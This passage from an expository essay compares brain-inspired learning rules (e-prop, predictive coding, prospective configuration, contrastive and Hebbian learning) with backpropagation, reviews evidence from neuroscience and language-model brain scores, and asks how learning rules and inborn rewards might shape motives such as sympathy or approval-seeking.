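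Biological evidence for traces includes synapses in the hippocampus that hold one for several seconds, which the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly describes in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026). Etter describes a cortical circuit that could control when learning happens. In this circuit, one kind of inhibitory neuron silences another, which briefly allows synapses on the main neurons' outer branches to change.

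The broadcast signal, usually proposed to be dopamine, is the weak point. If the river's silence triggered a signal of −1 across the whole network, the sound and smell weights would fall equally. Over many trials, random variation in behaviour can reveal which weights caused the error, but this is slow in a large network.

E-prop, a method for spiking networks with feedback loops, gives each neuron its own learning signal from the output:

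weight change = learning rate × sum over time of (receiving neuron's learning signal × trace)

In e-prop, each synapse updates its trace as events happen, so the network doesn't have to replay the past in reverse. Al Mubasher and Awad report tests of e-prop on recognising speech sounds, on two Atari games and on a task modelled on rodent experiments, where the network had to accumulate evidence before acting. E-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation on each, but it doesn't explain how the right signal would get from the output to each neuron.

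### Predictive coding

Predictive coding makes errors local by giving every layer its own. In the original theory, higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, and special neurons report the difference. To compare the method with an ordinary network, researchers usually run the predictions from input to output instead. Each neuron's error is then its actual activity minus the activity that the previous layer predicts for it, and the network tries to reduce a total called the energy:

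energy = ½ × sum of all squared errors

During learning, the input and the correct output stay fixed while the hidden neurons settle. For a hidden neuron with a slope of 1:

activity change = step size × (sum of (outgoing weight × error of the neuron it leads to) − own error)

Once the activity has settled, the weights change:

weight change = learning rate × error of the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron

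This last line has the same form as backpropagation's, but each error now measures a mismatch between neighbouring layers and could be represented by a nearby neuron. If the output influences the network's activity only very weakly, or if the weights change after the first few steps of settling, the updates match backpropagation's.

The network takes time to settle, and the activity rule uses outgoing weights, so feedback connections must still mirror the forward ones. Defenders reply that the learning rule changes both directions equally, so connections that start symmetric stay symmetric. If synapses also decay, any initial mismatch fades, much as weight decay erased the old gap between *s* and *p*.

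### Activity first, weights second

Researchers used to treat the shift in hidden activity as a side effect, and some tried to suppress it to approximate backpropagation more closely. The theory of **prospective configuration** holds that the shift makes this kind of learning work well. The network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights so that it produces this activity from the input alone.

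In the bear example, the outputs are fixed at silence and salmon. The river predicts an activity of 1 for the hidden neuron, the smell fits best with 1, and the silence fits best with 0. All the weights are equal, so the neuron settles at the average, 2/3. This leaves errors of −1/3 at the hidden neuron, −2/3 at sound and +1/3 at smell. The smell error appears only after the neuron settles, because its lower activity predicts too little salmon. Correcting this error raises the smell weight in the same update.

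| | River weight | Sound weight | Smell weight | Sound predicted | Smell predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Prospective configuration changes the predictions less than backpropagation does in one update, but most of that change is to the sound prediction. For every 0.1 drop in the sound prediction, the smell prediction drops by 0.017 under prospective configuration and by 0.056 under backpropagation.

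The same arithmetic applies to a learner that responds to seeing distress by helping and expecting thanks. If it gets no thanks but should still have helped, one backpropagation update weakens both the expectation and the tendency to help, whereas prospective configuration leaves the tendency to help mostly unchanged.

The theory's proposers measure this interference by **target alignment**, the cosine of the angle between the change needed in the output and the change the update produced. A value of 1 means no interference. In the bear example's first update, alignment is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. In random linear networks of up to 25 layers, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under prospective configuration. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) derives formulas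 for alignment in linear networks and finds that prospective configuration's advantage is largest when the networks are deep, narrow and already trained.

The researchers then compared the two methods on tasks that resemble situations animals face, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Most of these tests used small pictures of clothing and a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer.

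- **Small batches.** Animals learn from one experience at a time, whereas engineers usually average over many examples. When the weights changed after every single picture, prospective configuration learned faster and reached a lower error.
- **Continual learning.** The network alternated between two sets of five categories, switching after every four updates and using the same five output neurons for both. Prospective configuration forgot less of the set it wasn't practising and relearned it faster.
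- **Changing environments.** When the researchers regularly shuffled the meanings of half the labels, prospective configuration had a particularly large advantage.

It also did better with few examples, on three simple control problems such as balancing a pole, and in a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. But its proposers deliberately kept the clothing networks small because, they explain, large networks exceed 95% accuracy on those pictures under either rule, which leaves no room for a difference. The advantage may therefore matter less for large models with plenty of data than for an animal that has to learn from a few experiences.

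### Evidence from people and rats

The proposers also asked which rule better reproduces how people and animals learn. In one experiment, 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. In a later trial, they experienced the "blue" force on a red background. Afterwards, their movements on a blue background had changed, even though they had seen no blue during that trial.

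Backpropagation can't explain this in a network where each colour activates its own hidden neuron. It changes a weight in proportion to the sending neuron's activity, and the "blue" neuron is inactive when blue isn't shown. In prospective configuration, the familiar force activates that neuron from the output side, so its connections can change.

In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which paid off more often, and the better option sometimes switched. Brain scans suggested that after a loss, people lowered their estimate of the option they had chosen and raised their estimate of the other. A network with one hidden neuron for "which option is better" reproduced this when it learned by prospective configuration but not by backpropagation. In rats, unlearning the fear of one stimulus can restore the fear of a second stimulus that used to accompany it, even though the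 second is absent during the unlearning. Prospective configuration can also explain this kind of result.

These results support the idea that brains infer a hidden cause from feedback before they learn. They are weaker evidence about synapses, because the researchers built the hidden causes into most of the networks and fitted each rule's settings to the data. More abstract Bayesian models had already explained some of the same behaviour without assuming a particular learning rule.

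If people do learn this way, even an unwatched rescue might strengthen their approval-seeking, because a familiar reward could partly activate the idea of an approving audience. In the two-weight network, such a rescue can't change *p*, because *a* is zero.

### The case that the cortex approximates backpropagation

O'Reilly thinks known brain circuits can approximate backpropagation, so brains don't need an alternative. Backpropagation trains essentially every powerful neural network, and O'Reilly argues that a cortex capable of human intelligence should therefore approximate it too. The proposal develops the two-state idea behind contrastive Hebbian learning. The same neurons represent a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. The change in each neuron's activity serves as its error, so no neuron has to signal errors separately.

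The two states would come from the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction there. A few unusually strong connections from lower areas fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each burst replaces the prediction with what actually happened. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, where two-way connections spread the difference between the states across layers.

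Each synapse would then need to detect whether activity had risen or fallen. O'Reilly suggests it does this by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one, using two competing enzymes. CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, would follow the fast average, and DAPK1, which weakens it, would follow the slow one.

Jang and colleagues tested the prediction in 2026 on pairs of neurons in a laboratory preparation. They drove both neurons at 25 or 50 spikes per second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100 milliseconds, and repeated each pattern ten times. The middle columns below show the values the two formulas give for these rates, in arbitrary units.

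| Firing rate, first half then second half | Hebbian prediction | Contrastive prediction | Observed change in synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 then 25 | +1,250 | 0 | None |
| 25 then 50 | +3,125 | +1,875 | Stronger |
| 50 then 25 | +3,125 | −1,875 | Weaker |
| 50 then 50 | +5,000 | 0 | None |

Simple Hebbian learning doesn't explain these results, because the most active pair didn't change and two patterns with equal activity had opposite effects. The experiment supports the synaptic part of the proposal, but it can't show that the pulvinar delivers the right signals in a living brain or that the whole system computes something close to a gradient.

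O'Reilly also argues against predictive coding, which needs separate populations of neurons for predictions and errors. O'Reilly finds no significant evidence that the cortex has these separate populations. In the standard version, only errors travel up to higher areas, yet those areas clearly represent what is in view.

The argument from machines is weaker, because backpropagation's success shows that it is sufficient for powerful learning, not that it is necessary. Al Mubasher and Awad also attribute part of its dominance to today's chips, which are built for the large matrix multiplications it uses and handle sparse, local updates poorly.

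In both two-state methods and prospective configuration, activity changes before the weights do. The two theories differ over the effect of a strong outcome signal. Two-state methods match backpropagation's gradient when the signal is weak, but according to prospective configuration, a strong signal produces a different and better kind of learning. The pulvinar connections in O'Reilly's theory are unusually strong, so a cortex wired that way might depart from backpropagation in just the way prospective configuration describes.

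### How well the rules perform

*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared backpropagation with ten alternatives on standard image datasets. The numbers below are accuracies for a small convolutional network.

| Learning rule | Handwritten digits | Photographs, 10 categories | Photographs, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.6% | 73.6% | 52.5% |
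| Feedback alignment | 97.0% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Predictive coding | 99.1% | 56.1% | 16.3% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 91.7% | 33.2% | Failed to learn |
| Hebbian learning | 83.1% | 29.9% | Failed to learn |
| Equilibrium propagation | 26.7% | Failed to learn | Failed to learn |

Only Hebbian learning and spike-timing-dependent plasticity met all five of the researchers' criteria for biological plausibility, and both were among the worst performers. But such comparisons depend heavily on how well each method is set up. Another team had already reached 88.3% accuracy on the ten-category photographs with equilibrium propagation, by pulling the output towards the correct answer and then pushing it away.

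Plain feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a harder test with over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Methods that let the return connections learn to match the forward ones did much better. One of them, Weight Mirror, had an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation in the same network.

For a long time, depth was the main obstacle for predictive coding, because the error signal fades as it passes through many layers. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks of more than 100 layers with competitive results, though only on simple tasks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) then trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct category was missing from its five best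 guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

That network succeeded with equilibrium propagation, which pulls the output weakly towards the correct answer. On a harder set of small images, the weak pull clearly outperformed setting the output directly to a value closer to the correct answer. The weaker the pull, the closer the updates come to backpropagation's, so the result shows that a predictive coding network can imitate backpropagation on a large task. It doesn't show that the advantages of prospective configuration, which come from letting the activity shift a long way, persist on a task that large.

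A strictly local learning rule sends no error signal back through the network in any form. Al Mubasher and Awad found no such rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or in a large language model. Researchers therefore can't yet train a capable language model with a strictly local rule and compare its motives with those of a model trained with backpropagation.

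## Whether different learning rules reach different solutions

With small networks, unlike large language models, researchers can train the same network on the same data with several learning rules, wait until each version has learned the task, and compare what the versions learned. They have mostly studied how these networks handle new cases and how closely their activity resembles a brain's, so the results are only indirect evidence about motives.

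### Eight objects and fifteen properties

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, placed learning rules in a two-dimensional space. One dimension is how strongly the output layer feeds back to the hidden layer, and whether that feedback excites or inhibits it. The other is how much Hebbian learning the rule includes. A negative amount gives an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between neurons that are active together. Gradient descent is at the centre, with no Hebbian learning and almost no feedback. Contrastive Hebbian learning has excitatory feedback, and a version of predictive coding has inhibitory feedback.

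The network had 32 hidden units and learned which of 15 properties, such as having roots or being able to fly, belonged to each of eight objects. The objects formed a hierarchy, divided first into plants and animals, then into trees, flowers, birds and fish, and then into single kinds such as oak and pine. Each object had its own input neuron, so the inputs for an oak and a pine were no more similar than those for an oak and a salmon. The network could learn which objects were alike only from the properties they shared.

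Many of the rules reached zero error, but they learned in different ways. Children generally learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. Their knowledge can change in abrupt stages, and they sometimes hold beliefs that nothing in their experience supports, such as that worms have bones. Networks trained with gradient descent showed all three features. They separated plants from animals well before they separated oaks from pines, as expected from a method that learns the strongest patterns first. The tested version of predictive coding learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time.

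The child-like region of the map is centred on gradient descent, but it also includes contrastive Hebbian learning and mild versions of the other rules. Children's behaviour therefore rules out little except strong Hebbian learning, and it may not rule out even that. Cao and colleagues note that Hebbian learning might also proceed from broad to narrow if the inputs themselves formed a hierarchy. Real inputs probably do, since an oak looks more like a pine than like a salmon.

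After learning the task, the networks also represented the objects differently. Inhibitory feedback emphasised the difference between plants and animals, while excitatory feedback emphasised finer differences, such as that between oak and pine. With strong Hebbian learning, the hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy at all.

These differences affected how the networks generalised. The researchers taught each network one new fact about oaks, changing only the connections to a new output neuron, and tested which other objects it applied the fact to. Networks trained with gradient descent generalised according to the hierarchy. One network with excitatory feedback and a little anti-Hebbian learning had developed opposing patterns of activity for oak and pine, and it did not generalise according to the hierarchy even at the end of training.

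Something similar could happen to sympathy. Suppose two learners each represent a hurt child and a hurt dog with two hidden units, and both learn from a single lesson to help the child with an effort of 10. If the lesson changes each output weight in proportion to its hidden unit's activity for the child, the effort a learner makes for the dog depends on how much its activity patterns for the child and the dog overlap.

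| Learner | Activity for child | Activity for dog | Effort for child | Effort for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0.3 | 1 and −0.3 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Second | 0.3 and 1 | 0.3 and −1 | 10 | −8.3 |

Both learners can tell a child from a dog, and both can learn that each is alive, so a test of their knowledge might not distinguish them. But the first would help the dog, while the second would avoid it. A learning rule that affects internal representations could therefore affect whom a learner is kind to. However, Cao and colleagues used a linear network with only eight objects, and more varied data might remove such differences.

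### Brain-style rules and sharp minima

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested generalisation more directly in *Beyond accuracy*. They used recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other and so retain some memory of earlier inputs, to compare exact gradients with three brain-style learning rules, one of them a version of e-prop. All three rules leave out the parts of the gradient that depend on information unavailable at the synapse.

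The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits shown one row at a time, to produce a fixed wave pattern, and to judge whether two cues separated by a delay were the same. The tests added noise to the inputs or lengthened the delay. Performance fell more between training and testing in networks trained with the brain-style rules than in those trained with exact gradients, and the drop varied more from run to run. The networks trained with the brain-style rules also moved quickly towards sharp minima.

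Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting each brain-style update into two parts:

estimated gradient = ρ × exact gradient + error

The rule's estimate is ρ times the exact gradient, plus an error at right angles to it. For example, if the exact gradient is (10, 0) and the estimate is (2, 3), then ρ is 0.2 and the error is (0, 3). In the experiments, ρ was between about 0.02 and 0.3.

Near a minimum, the slope in the steepest direction is the curvature times the distance from the minimum. With learning rate η, one step changes that distance as follows:

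new distance = (1 − η × ρ × curvature) × old distance

The weights can settle only if η × ρ × curvature is between 0 and 2. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 60, using the exact gradient (ρ = 1) multiplies the distance from the minimum by −5 at each step, so the weights overshoot further each time and leave the minimum. With ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is −0.2, and the weights settle almost at once.

The curvature limit for the exact gradient is again 2/η, or 20 at this learning rate. A rule that follows a fifth of the gradient can settle wherever the curvature is below 100, a limit five times as high. With ρ = 0.02, the limit would be fifty times that of the exact gradient.

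The published theorem gives the limits as 1/η and 1/(ρη), which would be 10 and 50 here. Its proof applies the stability condition to the change in the weights rather than the updated weights. The usual condition, used above, doubles both limits to 2/η and 2/(ρη), so their ratio is still 1/ρ. The theorem assumes a network with one output that has reached zero error. It also gives only an upper limit, so a brain-style rule can settle in a sharp minimum but doesn't have to.

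To test the explanation, the researchers trained networks with exact gradients but multiplied each step by ρ. These networks also moved into sharply curved regions and generalised worse, which suggests that the short step along the gradient was the cause. The result also addresses the concern that the brain-style networks were simply less skilled. On the digits, the e-prop network reached only about 70% accuracy in training, but the network with shortened exact steps exceeded 95% and ended up in similarly sharp regions.

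In the example with an estimate of (2, 3), a learning rate five times as high would restore the full step of 10 along the gradient, but it would also raise the sideways error from 3 to 15, making the whole step 1.8 times as long as the exact one. When Liu and colleagues tried to compensate with a higher learning rate, the numbers in the network soon grew too large for the computer to handle. Starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it worked better, and they suggest that serotonin neurons might do something similar in the brain. This schedule led to flatter minima and slightly better generalisation, but exact gradients still did better.

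### Does noise make brains prefer flat minima?

Noisy updates are one reason to expect brains and networks to share a preference for flat minima, but the effect of noise depends on its direction. If random movement has variance σ² along a direction with a given curvature, it raises the average loss by

½ × curvature × σ²

With σ² = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.0005 where it is 0.1. Noise therefore raises the loss substantially at a sharp minimum only if it moves the weights in the steep directions.

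The noise in SGD tends to drive the weights out of sharp minima, because it comes from differences between training examples, and the loss is steep in the directions relevant to those examples. Liu and colleagues found that the errors of their brain-style rules mostly avoided the steep directions, so they did little to drive the weights out of sharp minima. The errors also limited how large the learning rate could be. For these rules, imperfect updates had the opposite effect to the one expected from the argument from noise.

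This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Brains have other sources of noise, such as the unreliable release of neurotransmitters, and nobody knows how the directions of this noise relate to the curvature of whatever a brain minimises. The brain might also use a different learning rule, such as equilibrium propagation. If the pull on the output were very weak, ρ would be close to 1, so the permitted curvature would be nearly the same as for gradient descent.

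The poorer generalisation matters more for motives than the sharpness does, because sympathy and approval-seeking can correspond to equally sharp minima. None of the three tasks gave the network a choice between goals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a brain-style rule would favour sympathy or approval-seeking. The results do suggest that two brain-style learners with the same experience could differ more in new situations than two networks trained with exact gradients.

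### Matching activity in monkeys

Different learning rules can still produce similar activity on the task that a network has learned. Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, trained recurrent networks on tasks that monkeys had performed during neural recordings. BPTT, or backpropagation through time, is the standard way to compute exact gradients in such networks. The researchers rotated each network's activity to fit the recordings as closely as possible, then measured the remaining angle, where a smaller angle means a closer match.

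They also changed the scale of the starting weights. The table shows the results for a reaching task, with the trained networks compared at the same accuracy.

| Scale of starting weights | Exact gradients | E-prop | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Switching between exact gradients and e-prop changed the angle by at most 0.014, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Changing the starting weights changed it by up to 0.063. An untrained network with the best starting scale came almost as close to the recordings as a trained network with the worst scale. Differences in architecture could also matter more than the learning rule.

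Older brain-style methods matched the recordings less well, including node perturbation, which makes random changes to a neuron's activity and keeps those that help. So the choice of rule can matter, even though exact gradients and e-prop gave similar results. On a third set of recordings, the gap between those two was wider than on the reaching task, with an average angle of 0.395 for exact gradients and 0.442 for e-prop.

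The two rules probably agree because e-prop behaves roughly like exact gradient descent with a lower learning rate plus some error, and changing the learning rate barely affected the match to the recordings. But Liu, Yang and Cueva prove that in a network with a single recurrent weight, e-prop can either converge to the solution that exact gradients find or move away from it, depending on the starting value.

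These findings are compatible with the poorer generalisation reported in 2022. The recordings show activity during familiar tasks, and two networks that match on those tasks can still differ when the delay is longer or the input is noisier. The two learners in the empty street are an extreme case. The method also can't identify which learning rule the brain uses, because several rules may produce the same activity by the end of learning.

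### Four rules and the human visual cortex

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained the same small convolutional network with four learning rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Leutenegger left a fifth network untrained and compared all five networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs.

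The comparison used **representational similarity analysis**. For each pair of photographs, this method measures how much the network's two responses differ and how much the brain's two responses differ. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. Individual units don't need to match individual neurons, because the method only compares which photographs produce similar responses in each system.

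In V1, the first cortical area to process vision, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the one trained with backpropagation scored 0.022. The brightness of each photograph, a single number, scored 0.054, so these results don't establish that architecture alone can make a network resemble early vision, or that training reduces the resemblance.

Leutenegger then reanalysed the result in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) and traced the untrained network's lead to a choice in processing the scans. If the pattern of activity common to all the photographs is left in, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly each photograph drives the whole area, which depends on the photograph's contrast. Removing that pattern largely eliminated the lead. When Leutenegger fitted a formula to predict the scans from each network's activity, the trained network did better than the untrained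 one in this dataset and for all eight people in a second one. Simple maps of brightness and contrast did better than any of the networks.

The original comparison also covered a brain area that responds to object shape. There, networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity resembled the brain more than the untrained network did, and the trained networks' scores did not differ reliably. However, all of these scores were below 0.01, so the test could have missed a real difference. The networks also differed in skill, with the backpropagation network recognising 75.0% of test images and the feedback alignment network 38.8%. In addition, the final layers of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks were trained with backpropagation.

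### When gradient descent looks Hebbian

Neuroscientists often take Hebbian changes in synapses as evidence against gradient descent in the brain. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, show that this inference can fail because gradient descent with weight decay can also produce Hebbian changes.

If a connection has weight 2 and loses 1% of its value at each step, the learning signal must add 0.02 on average to balance the decay once training has levelled off. When the sending neuron's activity is 1, the receiving neuron's is 2, so a Hebbian rule would also increase the weight. If the weight is −2, the learning signal must subtract 0.02 on average. The same input now gives the receiving neuron an activity of −2, so a Hebbian rule would also decrease the weight. In both cases, the learning signal changes the weight in the same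 direction as a Hebbian update would, whatever rule produced the signal.

Koplow and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a small transformer trained with SGD, the cosine rose from 0.00 without weight decay to 0.47 with moderate decay and 0.88 with strong decay. Adding random noise to the weights instead made the updates look anti-Hebbian.

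Despite this resemblance, Hebbian learning and SGD may find different solutions. Networks trained with Hebbian rules performed poorly, and their updates didn't align with SGD's at the end of training. Even a meaningless learning signal from a random network came to look partly Hebbian when the decay was strong enough. The pattern was also less regular in larger networks, where some layers became more anti-Hebbian as the decay increased. Hebbian changes in a mature brain are therefore weak evidence about how it learned, and they neither rule out gradient descent nor support it.

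### Language models and brain recordings

Language models learn by backpropagation. If their activity closely matched a human brain's, that would suggest that systems with different learning rules can still form similar representations. To look for a match, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, give the same text to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's activity. The **brain score** measures how well the formula predicts recordings that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

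*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early study of 43 models. In that study, GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset, meaning the variation that remains after allowing for noise in the recordings. Untrained models also scored well, which led some researchers to suggest that the transformer architecture is naturally brain-like.

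Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found simpler explanations. The earlier study had chosen its test sentences at random, so the formula was often fitted to neighbours of the sentences it had to predict. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring recordings resemble each other whatever the text means. Features that encoded only which sentences were close together in the same passage predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL. They accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

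When whole passages were held out, the untrained model explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained. The trained model explained more, but most of that came from the meanings of individual words. Grammar and the meanings of words in context added only a little.

Other evidence suggests that the match with brain activity does depend on learning language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained to fill in missing parts of text with similar models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The weakest text model had a brain score of 0.23, while no protein model scored above 0.03. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to be worse at predicting brain activity while trying to preserve their general language ability. These models did worse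 on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the match, so brain scores seem to reflect something useful for language, although removing the match might also have damaged other useful information.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a higher standard. A model had to predict brain activity better than both simple features of the text and deliberately spoiled inputs, such as the model's own activity shifted in time. Further tests checked whether the model reproduced the pattern of similarities between brains and came close to the agreement between repeated recordings. Models beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy, but in none did they beat the spoiled inputs as well. None of the 146 overall comparisons met the full standard.

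The tests could detect real structure in at least some of the data. In one dataset, recordings from one session matched those from another, and an artificial signal that Jia planted passed every test. In another dataset, even one person's brain did not reliably match another's, so a language model's failure there is less informative. The result means that a high brain score alone is poor evidence that a model and a brain process language in the same way, though Jia doesn't treat it as conclusive about all language models.

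### From similar representations to similar motives

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether representing the world much as people do would help a machine learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models, ranging from older text-embedding models to GPT-4o.

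Each set of similarity scores then served as the fixed representation of a simple learning agent. At every step the agent chose from ten actions and received a reward based on the human rating. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The agent predicts ratings from similarity:

predicted ratings = K\*ᵀ × K⁻¹ × ratings received

K holds the similarities between the actions the agent has tried, and K\* holds the similarities between those actions and new ones. When the agent has tried only one action, its prediction for a new one is the similarity times the rating. Suppose the agent steals some candy and receives a rating 30 points below neutral. If it represents stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar, it predicts −24 and will probably avoid it, but if it represents the two as only 0.1 similar, it predicts −3 and may have to steal the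 bicycle to learn its rating.

The results agreed with this reasoning. Agents earned higher ratings and took fewer immoral actions while learning when their similarity scores were closer to people's. They also chose better among the new actions. The pattern held for most of the ten qualities people rated, including honesty and fairness. When the task was to learn how difficult people found each action, more human-like representations gave no significant advantage on new actions. In simulations with made-up ratings, agents with very poor representations did worse than agents that treated every action separately.

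Wynn and colleagues also rewarded agents for the number of characters in each description. Human-like representations did not perform best on this task, so they don't make all learning easier. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States and covered a narrow set of actions. The researchers describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

If a reward favours kind acts, a learner that groups situations as people do should need fewer examples to extend kindness to new cases. The learning rule matters less for this if very different rules can produce similar representations. The experiment supports this step in the case for human-like motivations, because e-prop and exact gradients did so on the reaching task.

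But similar representations don't determine which motive a learner acquires. In this experiment, the reward was people's judgement of each action, so moral actions and highly rated actions were the same. An approval-seeker would benefit from human-like representations at least as much as a sympathetic learner, because it has to predict what people will approve of.

A further limit is that an agent rewarded for cruelty would learn to be cruel from the same similarities, just as quickly, and its representation would still match people's equally well. This follows from the agent's formula. If we measure ratings from neutral and reverse the sign of each one, every prediction changes sign and nothing else changes.

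Real networks can also represent something without acting on it, as the image classifiers did when they learned to tell cars from trucks but mostly answered according to the digit. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) suggests that human-like representations could at least prepare a model for more targeted changes. It cites work in which researchers find the internal activity associated with honesty and adjust it to make a model behave more honestly. A human-like representation of distress would make it easier to connect distress with a kind response, but something else, such as the reward, would have to determine whether the model helped, ignored or harmed someone in distress.

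## What the genome supplies: inborn rewards and starting conditions

In the experiment on moral ratings, people supplied the reward. People also praise and scold a child, but this affects learning only if the child's brain responds to it as good or bad. Genes build the circuits that produce this response, and also set the conditions from which learning starts.

### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The **learning subsystem** starts largely untrained and learns during life. It includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The **steering subsystem**, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify in detail. Some of these circuits control the body directly, for example by raising goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards and other teaching signals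 to the learning subsystem.

Genes still give the learning subsystem its learning rules, the large-scale layout of its connections, and settings such as how fast each region learns, according to Byrnes's essay *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. On this view, they don't supply useful content, so a newborn's cortex is like a network with random weights, and its outputs are no more likely to help than random ones.

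*Two subsystems*, the next essay in the series, compares a person with a squirrel. Both have a cortex that runs a broadly similar learning algorithm, but people learn to pursue social status and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes this mainly to the two brainstems rewarding different things, though he calls this explanation oversimplified.

The evidence for this division is suggestive. Some researchers attribute newborns' movements mostly to the brainstem, and according to a 2023 review, the cortex has no control over a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret, partly because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts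 of music. If researchers found that a newborn's cortex controls many useful behaviours it hasn't learned, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### How an inborn circuit can reward a learned concept

A dark shape that expands overhead often means that a bird is attacking. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. Genes can build this connection because both circuits form in the same way in every mouse. Genes couldn't use the visual cortex as the detector, because its neurons learn what to represent during life, and the genome doesn't specify which of them will respond to expanding shapes.

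The same difficulty applies to "friend". Byrnes calls it a **symbol grounding problem** because inborn circuits need some link to concepts that have no fixed location and no label. His example in *Symbol grounding and human social instincts* is an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts, but his knowledge of Rita, politics and grammar is learned. Learning can't explain the connection by itself, because it needs a signal that marks the remark as hurtful in the first place.

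Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors, which he calls **Thought Assessors**. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction, such as crying, a sweet taste or goosebumps, from whatever is active in the cortex. He expects there to be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum. *Big picture of motivation* describes how they work:

1. The cortex settles on a thought, such as a plan to eat some candy.
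2. The Thought Assessors turn the thought into a list of predictions, which Byrnes compares to a scorecard. One prediction might be that a sweet taste is likely very soon.
3. The predictions reach the steering subsystem along connections that genes have laid down. Its circuits can therefore use the "sweet taste" prediction without any information about what candy is.
4. These circuits combine the predictions with direct signals, such as hunger or pain. They then produce bodily reactions and a **valence**, which is an overall signal of how good or bad the thought is.
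5. A thought with a positive valence persists and can guide action. A thought with a negative valence fades, and the cortex produces another.
6. The reactions that actually occur train the Thought Assessors to predict better next time.

A small calculation shows how a predictor can find the right neuron. Suppose a child has an inborn reaction of comfort when a particular person plays with them. One cortical neuron represents the person and another represents the room. The predictor adds up its weights from the active neurons, and each weight changes by

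learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × neuron's activity

Both weights start at zero. On the first visit, both neurons are active and the reaction has strength 1, so with a learning rate of 0.25 both weights rise to 0.25. Later the child is alone in the room and feels no comfort, but the predictor still predicts 0.25, so the room's weight falls to about 0.19. If visits and time alone keep alternating, the weight from the person approaches 1 and the weight from the room approaches zero. The genome doesn't have to specify which neuron will represent the person, because learning strengthens the connection from whichever neuron predicts the reaction.

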